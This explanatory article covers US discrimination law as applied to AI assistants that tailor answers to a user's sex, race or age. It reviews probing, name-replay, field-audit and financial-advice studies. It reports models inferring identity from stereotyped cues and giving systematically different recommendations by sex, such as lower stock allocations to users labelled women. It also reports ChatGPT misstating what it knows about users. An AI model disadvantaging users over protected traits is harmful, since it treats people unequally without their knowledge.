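# Discrimination law and AI assistants that tailor answers to a user's race, sex, age or religion

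## What does it mean for an assistant to tailor answers to who you are, and what are the two theories of discrimination?

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and some other businesses from disadvantaging people because of traits such as race, sex, age or religion. AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They increasingly adapt their answers to the person asking, which is usually called personalization. Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, apply the word to any feature that fits a system to one user's tastes, habits, past or circumstances. Most personalization is harmless, such as suggesting meatless dinners to a vegetarian. Legal problems arise when the answer changes with a legally protected trait, or something closely tied to one, and someone is worse off as a result.

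### The credit card example

Suppose Claire and Daniel each ask an assistant which credit card to get, and the choice comes down to two. One has no annual fee and pays back 1% of spending. The other costs $95 a year and pays back 2%. The extra 1% exceeds the fee only for someone who spends more than $9,500 a year on the card. Claire and Daniel each spend $6,000 a year, so either of them would be about $35 a year worse off with the fee card.

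There are four versions of what happens next.

1. The stated-sex version. Claire mentions that she is a woman, and the model uses that fact in choosing. It recommends the fee card to her and the no-fee card to Daniel. Had she written "man", with the rest of her message unchanged, she would have got Daniel's answer.
2. The guessed-sex version. Claire never mentions her sex. The model guesses it from her first name, or from past chats about maternity clothes, and the guess changes the card.
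3. The income version. The model makes no use of anyone's sex. It responds to Claire's salary, which is lower than Daniel's, or to her hesitant wording, and takes either as a sign that the issuer of the no-fee card would turn her down. A man with her salary and her wording would get the same advice. But if the women who ask earn less on average than the men, more women than men end up with the fee card.
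4. The same-answer version. The assistant recommends the fee card to everybody. Claire and Daniel lose $35 each. Among all the people who ask, however, more of the women than of the men spend under $9,500 a year by card, so the one answer serves women worse as a group.

Claire cannot tell these apart. In each of them she reads one recommendation, probably with a sensible reason attached, and she never sees Daniel's.

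The people and sums are invented, but the setting is real. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and financial plans. It also describes a user who gets a credit card recommendation, checks the odds of approval and applies, all inside the chat, using technology from the financial software company Intuit. Intuit already runs a Credit Karma app in ChatGPT that offers cards and loans to fit a member's financial profile. PYMNTS's *AI Opens a New Distribution Channel for Credit* reports that the credit bureau Experian launched a card comparison app there in August 2026, which shows fees and rates in the conversation and then sends the user to offers that match their credit record. This kind of matching has the same structure as the income version, which shows that the structure is ordinary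 but is not evidence that either app disadvantages anyone.

### The two theories, and the terms they need

A protected characteristic is a trait on which a law forbids discrimination, and the list differs from law to law. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* compares the main statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 also covers marital status and the receipt of public assistance. Both cover sex, which is the protected characteristic in all four versions of the example. Neither covers income itself, but the credit statute would apply to a lender who marked Claire down because her income came from public assistance.

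Disparate treatment, called direct discrimination in Europe, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. American lawyers usually describe it as intentional discrimination, and the parties in court tend to argue over what the defendant would have done if only that characteristic had been different. The version in which the user states their sex is a clear case. The version in which the assistant guesses it seems to be the same wrong with an added step, though a company that never instructed its model to guess will say it did not intend to discriminate.

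Disparate impact, which Europeans call indirect discrimination, occurs when a neutral practice harms one protected group more than others. According to *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the harm need not be intended, but it must be unjustified and avoidable. The chapter dates from about 2022, and the standing of this theory in particular has changed since. The same-answer and income versions are both examples of disparate impact. In the same-answer version, the assistant could have asked each user how much they spend by card before recommending anything. A plaintiff would have to point to a less harmful alternative like this one.

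A proxy is a neutral-looking feature, such as a first name or a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic. Claire's name is a proxy in the guessed-sex version because it is relevant to the choice of card only through what it suggests about her sex. Her salary is harder to classify because it correlates with sex but also affects which issuers will accept her, and a defendant would rely heavily on that second fact.

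Stated characteristics are the ones a user tells the assistant, and inferred characteristics are the ones the model guesses from names, dialect, interests or past chats. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the two, using matched five-turn conversations for each of 50 scenarios. One set of conversations named the user's race, gender or age outright. Another only hinted at it, with one food, hobby, cultural reference or similar clue in each of the user's turns, and a third replaced the hints with neutral filler. If Claire states her sex, she knows what the assistant has been told, but if the assistant guesses it, the guess may be wrong or rest on a stereotype, and she has no obvious occasion to correct it. Berrick and Gray give the example of a system that assumes a user is poor because of the region where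 they live.

### Guessing a trait and responding to a cue

In implicit personalization, a model adapts its answer to a trait it has inferred about the user, without anyone asking it to. Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, illustrate this with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests an American, so the answer is brown. Someone who writes "colour" probably means a different ball, which is usually black and white. The guess helps the user here, but they count it as a harm if a model gives students of different socioeconomic backgrounds answers of different educational value, and as a mixed case if it tells believers in misinformation what they would like to hear. Implicit personalization is therefore neither good nor bad in itself, and they would have designers ask of each use, among other questions, whether it breaks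 an anti-discrimination law.

Their formal definition helps to separate the guessed-sex version from the income version. In their model of the process, the text of a question gives rise to two things: its meaning, and a guess B about the user's background. Either or both can then shape the answer Y. Implicit personalization takes place if there are two backgrounds b₀ and b₁ for which

P(Y | do(B = b₀)) ≠ P(Y | do(B = b₁)).

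The notation do(B = b) means setting the model's guess to b without changing the meaning of the question. The comparison uses whole distributions of answers because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. For Claire, B is "woman" or "man" and Y is the card. In the guessed-sex version, switching B changes the odds of the fee card. In the income version, switching B changes nothing, because the salary affects the answer through the meaning of the message, and the model's guess about her sex, if it has one, has no effect.

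Jin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that researchers could not simply locate B inside a large model and set it by hand. Instead, they rewrote each question in the style of another group, kept the meaning fixed and compared the answers. That works for their purposes, but it does not show whether a model inferred the user's sex or only responded to the wording. A model might respond to hesitant phrasing without inferring anything about who tends to write that way, and rewriting the question would still change the answer. The difference matters legally because a guess about sex points towards disparate treatment, while a response to wording alone points towards disparate impact.

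### Where the assistant's information comes from

The most obvious source of information about a user is the prompt, the message the user types. People sometimes reveal more in it than they notice. A request to polish a résumé usually includes a name, and often dates that reveal an age. Earlier messages in the same conversation are also a source. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) explains that the software typically attaches them, in full or in summary, to each new prompt before the model processes it. With voice assistants, the sound of the speaker could in principle add cues about age and gender, but the models in *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) made limited use of these cues, and their answers to speech largely showed the same leanings as their answers to text.

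Memory carries information from one conversation to the next. When ChatGPT gained memory in April 2024, it mostly stored what users asked it to store. Since April 2025, a background process has also drawn on past chats, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the 2026 version as picking up context that comes up naturally in conversation, without being asked. Under the older design, Claire would probably have had to ask the assistant to remember a fact. Now a remark about her maternity leave, made months ago while she was planning a holiday, could in principle be available to the assistant when she asks about cards.

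Assistants can also draw on account data. Many services ask for a date of birth, a location and a sex or gender at sign-up, and Sampson and Bogen note that the software may add such settings to prompts behind the scenes. It may also add a profile that another model has compiled from the user's behavior, and they warn that it can be hard to tell which characteristics such a profile captures. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use files, connected apps such as Gmail and, when the user lets it refer to past chats, the account name. Users who link their bank accounts also give it their balances, transactions, investments and debts. A list of sources may appear below a personalized answer, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response, so an empty list would not prove to someone in Claire's position that her sex played no part.

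The last source is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every conversation and that the user may never see. The developer is the company that builds a model, and a deployer, such as a bank or a recruiter, offers it to the public. (Anthropic calls deployers "operators", and OpenAI calls its business customers "developers".) The deployer writes the system prompt and can include both facts about customers and rules for handling them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a description of intended model behavior that the company has since reorganized, acknowledged that users may be unaware of such messages. It also allowed OpenAI's own rules to vary with characteristics of the user, giving age as an example.

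A bank could therefore produce the stated-sex version deliberately, by passing along each customer's sex with an instruction to act on it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that by default Claude should refuse to facilitate illegal discrimination against users based on protected characteristics, whatever the operator says. Because this rule covers only illegal discrimination, it settles the stated-sex version but gives only as much guidance on the income version as the law does.

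### The person asking and the person judged

Claire is the assistant's user, and the complaint in the example is that it served her badly. The more familiar complaint about AI and discrimination comes from someone who isn't the user, such as a job applicant whose résumé an employer has run through a model. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, calls fairness to the user "first-person" and fairness to the people whom a system ranks "third-person". One conversation can involve both. In the study's example, Lakisha asks a chatbot to help her write a reference for Emily. The quality of the help matters to Lakisha, and the content of the letter matters to Emily.

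Older research deals mostly with people being judged, such as loan applicants, defendants awaiting sentence and job candidates. This is partly because decisions are easier to measure. Researchers can count loan approvals by group and compare the rates, and a common standard of fairness, statistical parity, is based on that comparison. A chatbot's reply is text that may differ the next time, so there is no approval rate to compute. Another reason is that chatbots are new and people use them for different things. Eloundou and colleagues suggest that individuals may use them more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's, and OpenAI's usage policies at the time prohibited certain high-stakes automated decisions about people.

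The law has a historical reason to focus on exclusion. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* traces the federal statutes to campaigns against exclusion from schools, jobs, housing, credit, and places such as hotels and restaurants. In the 1970s, for instance, creditors would make a woman reapply for credit when she married, usually in her husband's name. Congress legislated sector by sector, so a typical statute regulates how one kind of gatekeeper, such as an employer, a creditor, or a school with federal funding, treats the people who come to it. Methods of proof developed around the same kind of case. In one standard framework for employment cases, plaintiffs begin by showing that they were qualified for a position and did not get it. Claire received poor advice, but she hasn't applied for anything or been turned down.

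The line is less firm than this suggests. If Claire follows the recommendation and applies for the card in the same chat window, she turns from a user into an applicant within minutes, and a lender then judges her in the ordinary way. At least one of the older statutes also covers something close to advice. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 lists and prohibits ways a housing agent might subtly mislead or discourage clients from protected groups, even though an agent who talks a family out of a house has not refused to sell it to them.

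## How do assistants infer who a user is, and how much do their answers change?

A language model can guess a user's sex or race from remarks about food and hobbies, and researchers can detect the guess inside the model even when its answers never mention it. Estimates of how much the guess changes the model's advice vary, mostly because the measured effect depends heavily on how researchers present the user to the model.

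### Detecting a guess inside the model

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three models, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. In each conversation, a simulated user greeted the model and then took six more turns, asking for advice about a food, a drink, a hobby or a teasing remark from friends. Some greetings stated the user's age, sex, race or socioeconomic status, and others did not. The later turns mentioned either neutral items, such as bread and watching movies, or items stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men.

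All three are open models, so researchers can inspect the numbers inside them as well as the answers. These numbers, called activations, are what the model computes as it processes a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact off them. If h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, the probe gives each group k the score

w_k · h + b_k

and predicts the group with the highest score. The weights w_k and constants b_k come from training examples, which in this case were the greetings alone. Some greetings stated a trait and some did not, so the probe had one class for each group and another for "no information". To take a reading later in a conversation, the researchers added an unfinished sentence, "I think the race of this user is", and applied the probe to the activations that followed. They then removed the sentence, so it never affected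 the rest of the conversation.

The probe learned what the model's activations look like after a user states their race. So if it predicts "Asian" for someone who has only mentioned miso soup, the model's internal state resembles its state after a user says they are Asian.

Stereotypical conversations shifted the probes' readings of who the user was, most strongly in Gemma. After conversations full of stereotypically Asian items, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Stereotypes about women, men, teenagers and Hispanic people also shifted the readings of both models significantly. The models' answers revealed much less than the probes. When the simulated user asked directly, "What is my race?" or the equivalent for another trait, the models named the stereotyped group at most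 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian items, the user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Asking an assistant what information it has about you is an unreliable way to find out. For *Personalization Double Binds*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts ask it, "What is my name?" Of the users who had entered their name in ChatGPT's settings, 39% were told that it did not know. Of those who had not, 24% (36 users) were given a name anyway, and 15 of those names were wrong.

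Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes in the scripted conversations but did not always remove it. Neplenbroek and her co-authors had some users state one identity and then mention items tied to another, such as a man who asks about clothing design. For several groups, including white and non-binary users, Gemma's probe then predicted the stereotyped group 56.4% to 74.2% of the time and the stated group only 23.9% to 39.3%. Llama was more robust, but its probe still predicted the wrong sex up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes also affected Gemma's answers, with an extra 7.8% to 26.3% of its replies to indirect questions mentioning the stereotyped sex.

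Researchers can also use the probe to change the model's guess. They multiply the probe's weights for a chosen group by a factor N and add the result to the activations, so that h becomes h + N·w_k. This is close to the operation do(B = b) in the formal definition of implicit personalization. Replacing a guess seems to be easier than deleting it. Pushing the models toward the identity the user had stated worked well, and their answers mentioned that identity more often. Pushing them toward "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before.

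These figures warrant caution. The three models are small and have been superseded, and six stereotyped remarks in a row is a much denser signal than most people give off. The probe also makes odd errors, with Llama and Gemma drifting toward classing the user as a child after neutral conversations. Even when a probe can read a model's guess about the user, the model may not use that guess when it recommends a credit card. Researchers have to compare recommendations to find out whether it does.

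### Replaying real chats under different names

The largest early comparison came from OpenAI. Eloundou and colleagues ran a counterfactual audit, a test that compares answers to the same question when only the user's apparent identity changes. Their 2024 results are out of date because OpenAI has superseded all six models they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, but the approach is still in use. OpenAI's system cards (safety reports that accompany its models) for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both list a first-person fairness evaluation.

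The team began with about 1.1 million English prompts that paying ChatGPT users wrote between late 2023 and early January 2024. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different reply might have changed what the user wrote next. They then generated new answers as if the user had a particular first name. They gave the model the name through either ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions, a profile users can write about themselves. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in roughly 15% of a user's chats.

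People could not have read all the answers, so another model, GPT-4o, compared them in pairs. Each comparison included the question and two answers, but not which name had produced each answer. GPT-4o judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would.

Chance complicates this measurement, because answers vary from one run to the next. One user asked for projects in "ECE", which ChatGPT sometimes took to mean education and sometimes engineering. Suppose it picks each half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype although the name had no effect. In another quarter the assignment will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the forward rate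 and averaged over prompts x:

H = E[h_F(x) − h_R(x)]

In the coin-flip case, the net rate is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If women got education 60% of the time and men 40%, the forward rate would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the reverse rate 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The net rate would then be 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20, which equals the true difference between the sexes.

On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful sex stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2% when it was asked to write a story, while the other models stayed under 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than for sex, except in restaurant recommendations. The team found no significant difference by sex or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers, on measures such as accuracy and clarity. Before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model toward preferred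 answers, four models showed roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as they did afterward.

These numbers are reassuring, but they measure only stereotyping, and Claire's case raises a broader question. A card with a fee and a card without one are both reasonable recommendations, and neither reflects an obvious stereotype about women, so a consistent difference between them would probably have scored close to zero. The judge also had no information about how much the user spends, so it could not have marked either card as worse. Its verdicts on sex stereotypes correlated closely with those of human raters (0.86), but the correlation fell to 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

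The wording around the name may also have mattered. When OpenAI passes a user's custom instructions to the model, it adds a message that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came through memory instead. If a company built a financial assistant on the same model and passed the name along without such a message, it could not use these results to predict how the assistant would respond.

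Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that people in different groups write in different styles and about different topics, and that swapping a name changes neither. Their method therefore cannot detect a model that gives women worse answers because of how women tend to phrase their questions.

### The same questions from real accounts

In a field audit, real people put the same questions to an assistant through their own accounts, with whatever names, settings and memories those accounts contain, and researchers compare the answers by group. In April and May 2025, Wang and colleagues recruited 800 Americans for one through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. Half used ChatGPT and half used Google's Gemini. Each half contained 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 White women and 100 White men.

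Participants turned personalization on and pasted each of 13 standard questions into a new chat. Nine asked for recommendations, including haircuts, movies, college majors, credit cards and neighborhoods in California. The other four were science problems and moral judgments that have a correct answer on standard tests. The team analyzed the restaurant question separately because its answers depend on where someone lives. For the remaining 12 questions, the team preregistered 22 comparisons by sex or race, meaning it committed to them publicly before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from picking out the striking comparisons afterward.

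For each comparison they worked out how often each item appeared. Let p_i be the share of item i among the recommendations to men, q_i its share among those to women, and m_i the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the groups is

√( ½ Σ p_i log(p_i/m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log(q_i/m_i) ).

The distance is zero when men and women get the same mix and grows as the mixes diverge. Any two groups will differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced a distance as large as the real one. They then corrected for the number of comparisons to limit the share of false positives among their findings.

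Most of the differences were not statistically significant. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women, which is little cause for concern. But Gemini's suggestions of credit cards and neighborhoods also differed significantly by sex. It tended to suggest cards with lower annual fees and neighborhoods with lower median incomes to women than to men.

Of the evidence in these studies, this is the closest to Claire's situation. The difference runs in the opposite direction from the invented example, and a lower fee is not necessarily worse. For someone with Claire's spending, it is better. The significance test covers which cards appeared, not what they cost, and Wang and colleagues describe the gaps in fees and incomes as minimal and in need of further analysis. The neighborhood results are harder to dismiss, because a list of five places may determine where a buyer starts looking.

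The audit also doesn't show why Gemini's answers differed. The question was the same, but Gemini could draw on each user's search history, which may have differed between men and women. It may have guessed the user's sex and acted on the guess, or it may have responded to past searches about travel or money that differ by sex on average. The first would match the guessed-sex version of the card example, and the second would be closer to the income version.

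For most other questions, answers varied little between users. Of 387 people who got usable answers about what to cook, 378 got both Italian and Mexican food among the five suggestions, and four got Ethiopian. When a chatbot did appear to tailor its answer, the result often didn't fit the user. ChatGPT recommended Grindr, a dating app mainly for queer men, to 60 participants, only two of whom identified as queer men.

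The lack of significant differences is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a chatbot offered a card to about half of its users, a gap of five percentage points between the sexes would be only one standard error, so an audit with 200 men and 200 women per chatbot would usually miss it. The participants were also younger than the population and probably more at ease with technology.

The audit is also dated, because it tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have superseded. The version of ChatGPT it tested personalized answers mainly from a bank of saved memories, which was empty for 40% of the ChatGPT participants. ChatGPT now draws on past chats in the background, so it has far more information about each user. A repeat on the models of late 2026 might find larger gaps for that reason, or smaller ones if training has improved, and the 2025 figures do not show which is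 more likely.

### Why simulated users show larger gaps

Before Wang and colleagues, researchers had mostly studied personalization by stating the user's identity in the prompt. For comparison, the team also used this method to put their own questions to the same models. In one version, they added "Keep in mind that I am Black", or the equivalent for another group. GPT-4o mini then recommended the film *Black Panther* to 100% of the simulated Black users and 6% of the White ones. It recommended *Little Women* to all of the simulated women and none of the men, and *Mad Max: Fury Road* to 98% of the men and none of the women. Gemini gave almost the same results. In the field audit, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to one of its 400 users, 200 of whom were Black. A milder version of the prompt, which gave only a name that suggests a race or sex, also produced larger differences than the field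 audit.

The answers change partly because "keep in mind" is an instruction. Someone who asks for five movies and tells the model to keep in mind that they are Black is, on a natural reading, asking for movies that suit a Black viewer, so a different answer is unsurprising. Simulated users are also identical apart from the label, so any effect it has appears in all of them. Two hundred real Black users have different tastes and chat histories, and many have never told the assistant their race.

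In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's answers depend on the way a user's age, sex or race is signalled. They put 1,666 questions to seven models, including GPT-4o mini and since-superseded versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The questions covered medical, legal and salary advice, benefits, political topics and everyday moral disputes. The researchers signalled the user's traits in six ways. Four used a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the system prompt or the user's own message. The other two used a past conversation, either real or generated by a language model. They tested each type of signal on 24 combinations of task and trait, and collected more than 10 million answers in total.

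An outright statement in the user's message produced significant differences between groups in 20 of the 24 combinations, compared with 9 for real past conversations, the most natural of the six signals, and 1 for a name in the system prompt. In only 2 of the 9 cases found with real conversations, at least one other signal reproduced the same pattern of differences between groups. On two of the tasks, real conversations and outright statements produced opposite differences between Black and White users. Models advised older users to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often than younger ones, but only when the user's age was stated explicitly.

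Weeber and colleagues conclude that models treat an outright statement of who the user is as a signal to tailor the answer, but do not seem to connect a name or a chat history to the same internal idea of the user. The second conclusion seems to conflict with the probe results, which Neplenbroek also worked on. The two can be reconciled because the scripted conversations contained only stereotypes, while real ones contain few, and because Weeber and colleagues examined only answers, not activations. A model may guess who the user is from many clues close together, but infer little or nothing from an ordinary chat.

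The evidence beyond the field audit also counts. Nine out of 24 is not a small number, though it may be somewhat inflated, since each group was represented by just five real conversations and some of the gaps may come from what those particular people discussed. People also do state their identity. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 Americans to write their own requests for financial advice, and about 17% of the prompts revealed the writer's sex, either directly or through words such as "mother" or "wife". The respondents knew that the model had no other information about them, which would have encouraged such details, but the stated-sex version of Claire's case is evidently realistic.

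Audits that type in an identity test whether a stated trait can change an answer when everything else stays the same, while audits of real accounts test whether groups of users actually receive different answers, whatever the cause. The *Black Panther* figures are therefore a very poor estimate of what Black users ordinarily experience. The field audit found little difference, but that doesn't prove the models ignore race when a user mentions it.

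### What users want

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 1,200 people, showing each of them 20 questions from a list of 60 and asking which ones they would want a personalized answer to. Demand was highest for what to make for dinner, at 66%, and lowest for a short piece of programming, at 21%. Low-risk investments were near the middle, at 48%. The list had no question about credit cards or where to buy a house, so the survey cannot show whether people would welcome the differences that Gemini produced.

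Most people did not want their race or sex to affect the answers to most questions. Black respondents wanted answers to reflect their race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. Women wanted answers to reflect their sex for 23.0% of questions, compared with 19.9% for men. Preferences varied considerably by topic, with 37% wanting movie recommendations to take account of sex and 25% wanting haircut recommendations to take account of race. In the field audit, the chatbots did little to tailor movie recommendations to sex or haircut recommendations to race.

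The groups that wanted more tailoring were also more worried about it. On a scale from 0 to 10, Black respondents rated their worry about stereotyped answers at 6.4, against 3.6 for White respondents. But they were also more worried about overly generic answers, at 6.2 against 4.8. Women showed the same pattern relative to men, although the gap on generic answers was small. Wang and colleagues call this a double bind and describe it in terms of discrimination theory. A user who reveals her group to the assistant risks direct discrimination, while one who hides it risks indirect discrimination because the default answer suits somebody else. This is a philosophical use of the terms, and a court would want to see more than a generic answer such as a bland list of recipes. But the double bind does show that an assistant that ignores group identity altogether would not satisfy everyone whom discrimination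 law protects.

People's stated preferences may also be a poor guide to whether they will accept personalization once they have seen it. At the start of the field audit, 68% of the ChatGPT participants did not know that the memory bank existed. After learning about it, 91% said they would use it. By the end, after seeing 13 answers from their own accounts, only 26% wanted to keep personalization on.

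### Separating the label from the writing

A person may want investment advice to fit her circumstances without wanting it to fit her sex. Name replays and field audits can't distinguish these two kinds of tailoring very well, because a name replay holds the writing fixed and a field audit lets everything vary. Choukhmane and colleagues designed an experiment that varies the writing and the label separately.

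The researchers call a difference supply-driven if it comes from the model's response to a user's group label, and demand-driven if it comes from what members of different groups write. They took their prompts from the survey mentioned above, in which each respondent described their financial situation and asked how much to spend in the coming year and how to invest their savings. After screening, 952 sets of prompts remained. The main model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a smaller model converted its written advice into dollar amounts. The researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 onward. In each simulated year, a person received advice based on a prompt by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, with the ages and sums in the prompt changed to match the simulated person's.

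To separate supply from demand, they took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's sex and added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at the start, at random. A woman's prompt was therefore as likely to carry the label "man" as the label "woman". They then estimated

Y_it = β_D · FemaleAuthor_it + β_S · FemaleLabel_it + δ_it + ε_it.

Here Y_it is the outcome for simulated person i at age t, such as the change in the share of savings that the model recommends holding in diversified stock funds. FemaleAuthor is 1 if a woman wrote the prompt and 0 if a man did, and FemaleLabel is 1 if the added label was "woman". δ_it limits the comparison to people of similar age, income and employment status, and ε_it is the unexplained remainder. β_D is the demand effect, because it compares prompts by women and men that carry the same label. β_S is the supply effect, because it compares the two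 labels on prompts by writers of the same sex. Because the labels were assigned randomly, β_S is a causal estimate.

The results for stock funds, in percentage points and with standard errors in parentheses, were as follows.

| Comparison | Writing (demand) | Label (supply) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women relative to men | −0.96 (0.15) | −0.54 (0.15) | −1.50 (0.21) |
| Black relative to White | +0.66 (0.21) | +0.03 (0.18) | +0.69 (0.28) |
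| Asian relative to White | −0.65 (0.26) | −0.16 (0.18) | −0.81 (0.31) |

Changing only the label on a man's prompt from "man" to "woman" lowers the recommended share of savings in stock funds by 0.54 percentage points. Using a woman's prompt with the label "man" lowers it by 0.96 points, and changing both the prompt and the label lowers it by 1.50 points. The writing therefore accounts for 64% of the total gap and the label for 36%, which Choukhmane and colleagues round to two-thirds and one-third. For someone with $50,000 in savings, the total gap is $750 less in stock funds, of which $270 is due to the label.

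These amounts are too small for any individual to detect. When the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended share in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points (the median standard deviation), about 12 times the effect of the label. A woman who asked once as herself and once as a man therefore could not tell whether the label had changed the answer. The effect appears only in averages over a very large number of answers.

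Small differences can still add up. When the simulation used only women's prompts, in their original form, average wealth at age 60 was about $60,000, or 4.1%, lower than when it used only men's prompts, mainly because of lower stock holdings. The label can't be assumed to explain a third of that gap, because the experiment measured one round of advice at a time and used an explicit label that most of the respondents had not written. Choukhmane and colleagues warn against combining the two results. Prompts by people who had never used AI for financial guidance led to $100,000 less wealth than prompts by people who had, a larger gap than the one between women and men.

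For riskier holdings such as individual stocks and cryptocurrency, by contrast, the gap between women and men was 0.19 points and came entirely from the writing. The estimates for saving rates were too imprecise to show any difference between the sexes.

The race label had no detectable effect. Prompts by Black respondents led to slightly higher allocations to stock funds than prompts by White respondents, and prompts by Asian respondents to slightly lower ones, but both differences came from what people wrote. The standard error of the Black–White estimate is still compatible with a label effect of about a third of a point in either direction. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may train models more strictly against treating people differently by race than by sex. They add that such training would teach a model to be careful with a bare "I am Black", so the result does not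 rule out a response to names, dialect or other subtle cues.

The label "woman" may matter because the model uses sex as a rough sign of how much risk a person will tolerate, or because it repeats a stereotype from its training data. The experiment does not show which. The effect is probably not limited to one model. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Richard Foltyn and Jonna Olsson, who found that 33 models recommended on average 1.8 points less in stocks to women in scenarios the researchers had written. The general pattern of advice from GPT-5.2 also held for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, which makes this the most current of the studies discussed here. However, the split between label and writing in the table is for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI has released several models since.

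The demand-driven part seems unobjectionable at first, because an adviser should respond to what a client writes. Men's prompts more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women's more often mentioned debt, certificates of deposit and credit unions. When a prompt expressed a preference about risk, for example, the model recommended about 2 percentage points less in stocks, whoever wrote it.

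But the model may also guess the user's sex from the writing. If GPT-5.2 infers from a mention of credit unions that the user is probably a woman, and lowers the stock share for that reason, the equation counts the reduction as demand. The added label should discourage such guessing, yet in the scripted conversations with smaller models, stereotyped content sometimes overrode an identity that the user had stated. The supply figure of 0.54 points therefore measures only the response to an explicit label. The total response to a user's sex could be larger, because the other 0.96 points may include some of it. It could also be smaller in ordinary use, because most people do not state their sex, and evidence from Weeber and colleagues suggests that explicit statements have the strongest effect. A probe might help settle this, but GPT-5.2 is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot examine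 its activations.

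## Does discrimination law reach a chatbot's answers at all?

Congress legislated sector by sector, so the United States has no general law against treating people differently. Each statute covers only certain actors and transactions. A magazine columnist who recommended one credit card to women and another to men would not violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because columnists don't lend money. A general-purpose assistant is in much the same position under most federal statutes. It faces more legal risk under some states' public accommodation laws, and the lawsuits over Facebook's advertising are the best available guide to how far those laws extend.

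### Federal law, sector by sector

| Sector | Who is covered | Is a general-purpose assistant covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Lenders, people who regularly arrange credit and, for some purposes, people who regularly refer applicants to lenders | Probably not for explaining cards; possibly for sending users to issuers |
| Employment | Employers above a minimum size, employment agencies, unions | Probably not for career advice; possibly for matching users with vacancies |
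| Housing | Sellers, landlords, agents, mortgage lenders, and anyone who publishes a discriminatory housing ad | Unclear for lists of neighborhoods; more likely for actual listings |
| Health care | Health programs that receive federal money | Not merely because users ask about symptoms |
| Insurance | Mainly insurers and their agents, under state law | Not unless it sells or solicits insurance |

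The credit statute protects applicants from discrimination by creditors. When Claire asks ChatGPT which card to get, she has not applied for anything, and OpenAI is not offering to lend to her. But Regulation B, which implements the statute, uses a wider definition of "creditor" for its bans on discriminating against applicants and discouraging people from applying. That definition includes anyone who regularly refers applicants, or prospective applicants, to lenders in the ordinary course of business. Car dealers and real estate brokers are the usual examples. An assistant that displays card offers and passes the user to an issuer does something similar, and a fee for each referral would strengthen the comparison. The comparison is weaker when an assistant only names a card in an answer.

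Employment law has a similar boundary. Title VII covers employment agencies as well as employers, and it defines an agency as anyone who regularly undertakes, paid or unpaid, to find workers for employers or jobs for workers. A service that matches users to vacancies might fit that definition, but one that only polishes résumés does not. A company may also be liable as an employer's agent. A federal court in California has allowed a claim against the hiring-software vendor Workday to proceed on that theory, as *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes.

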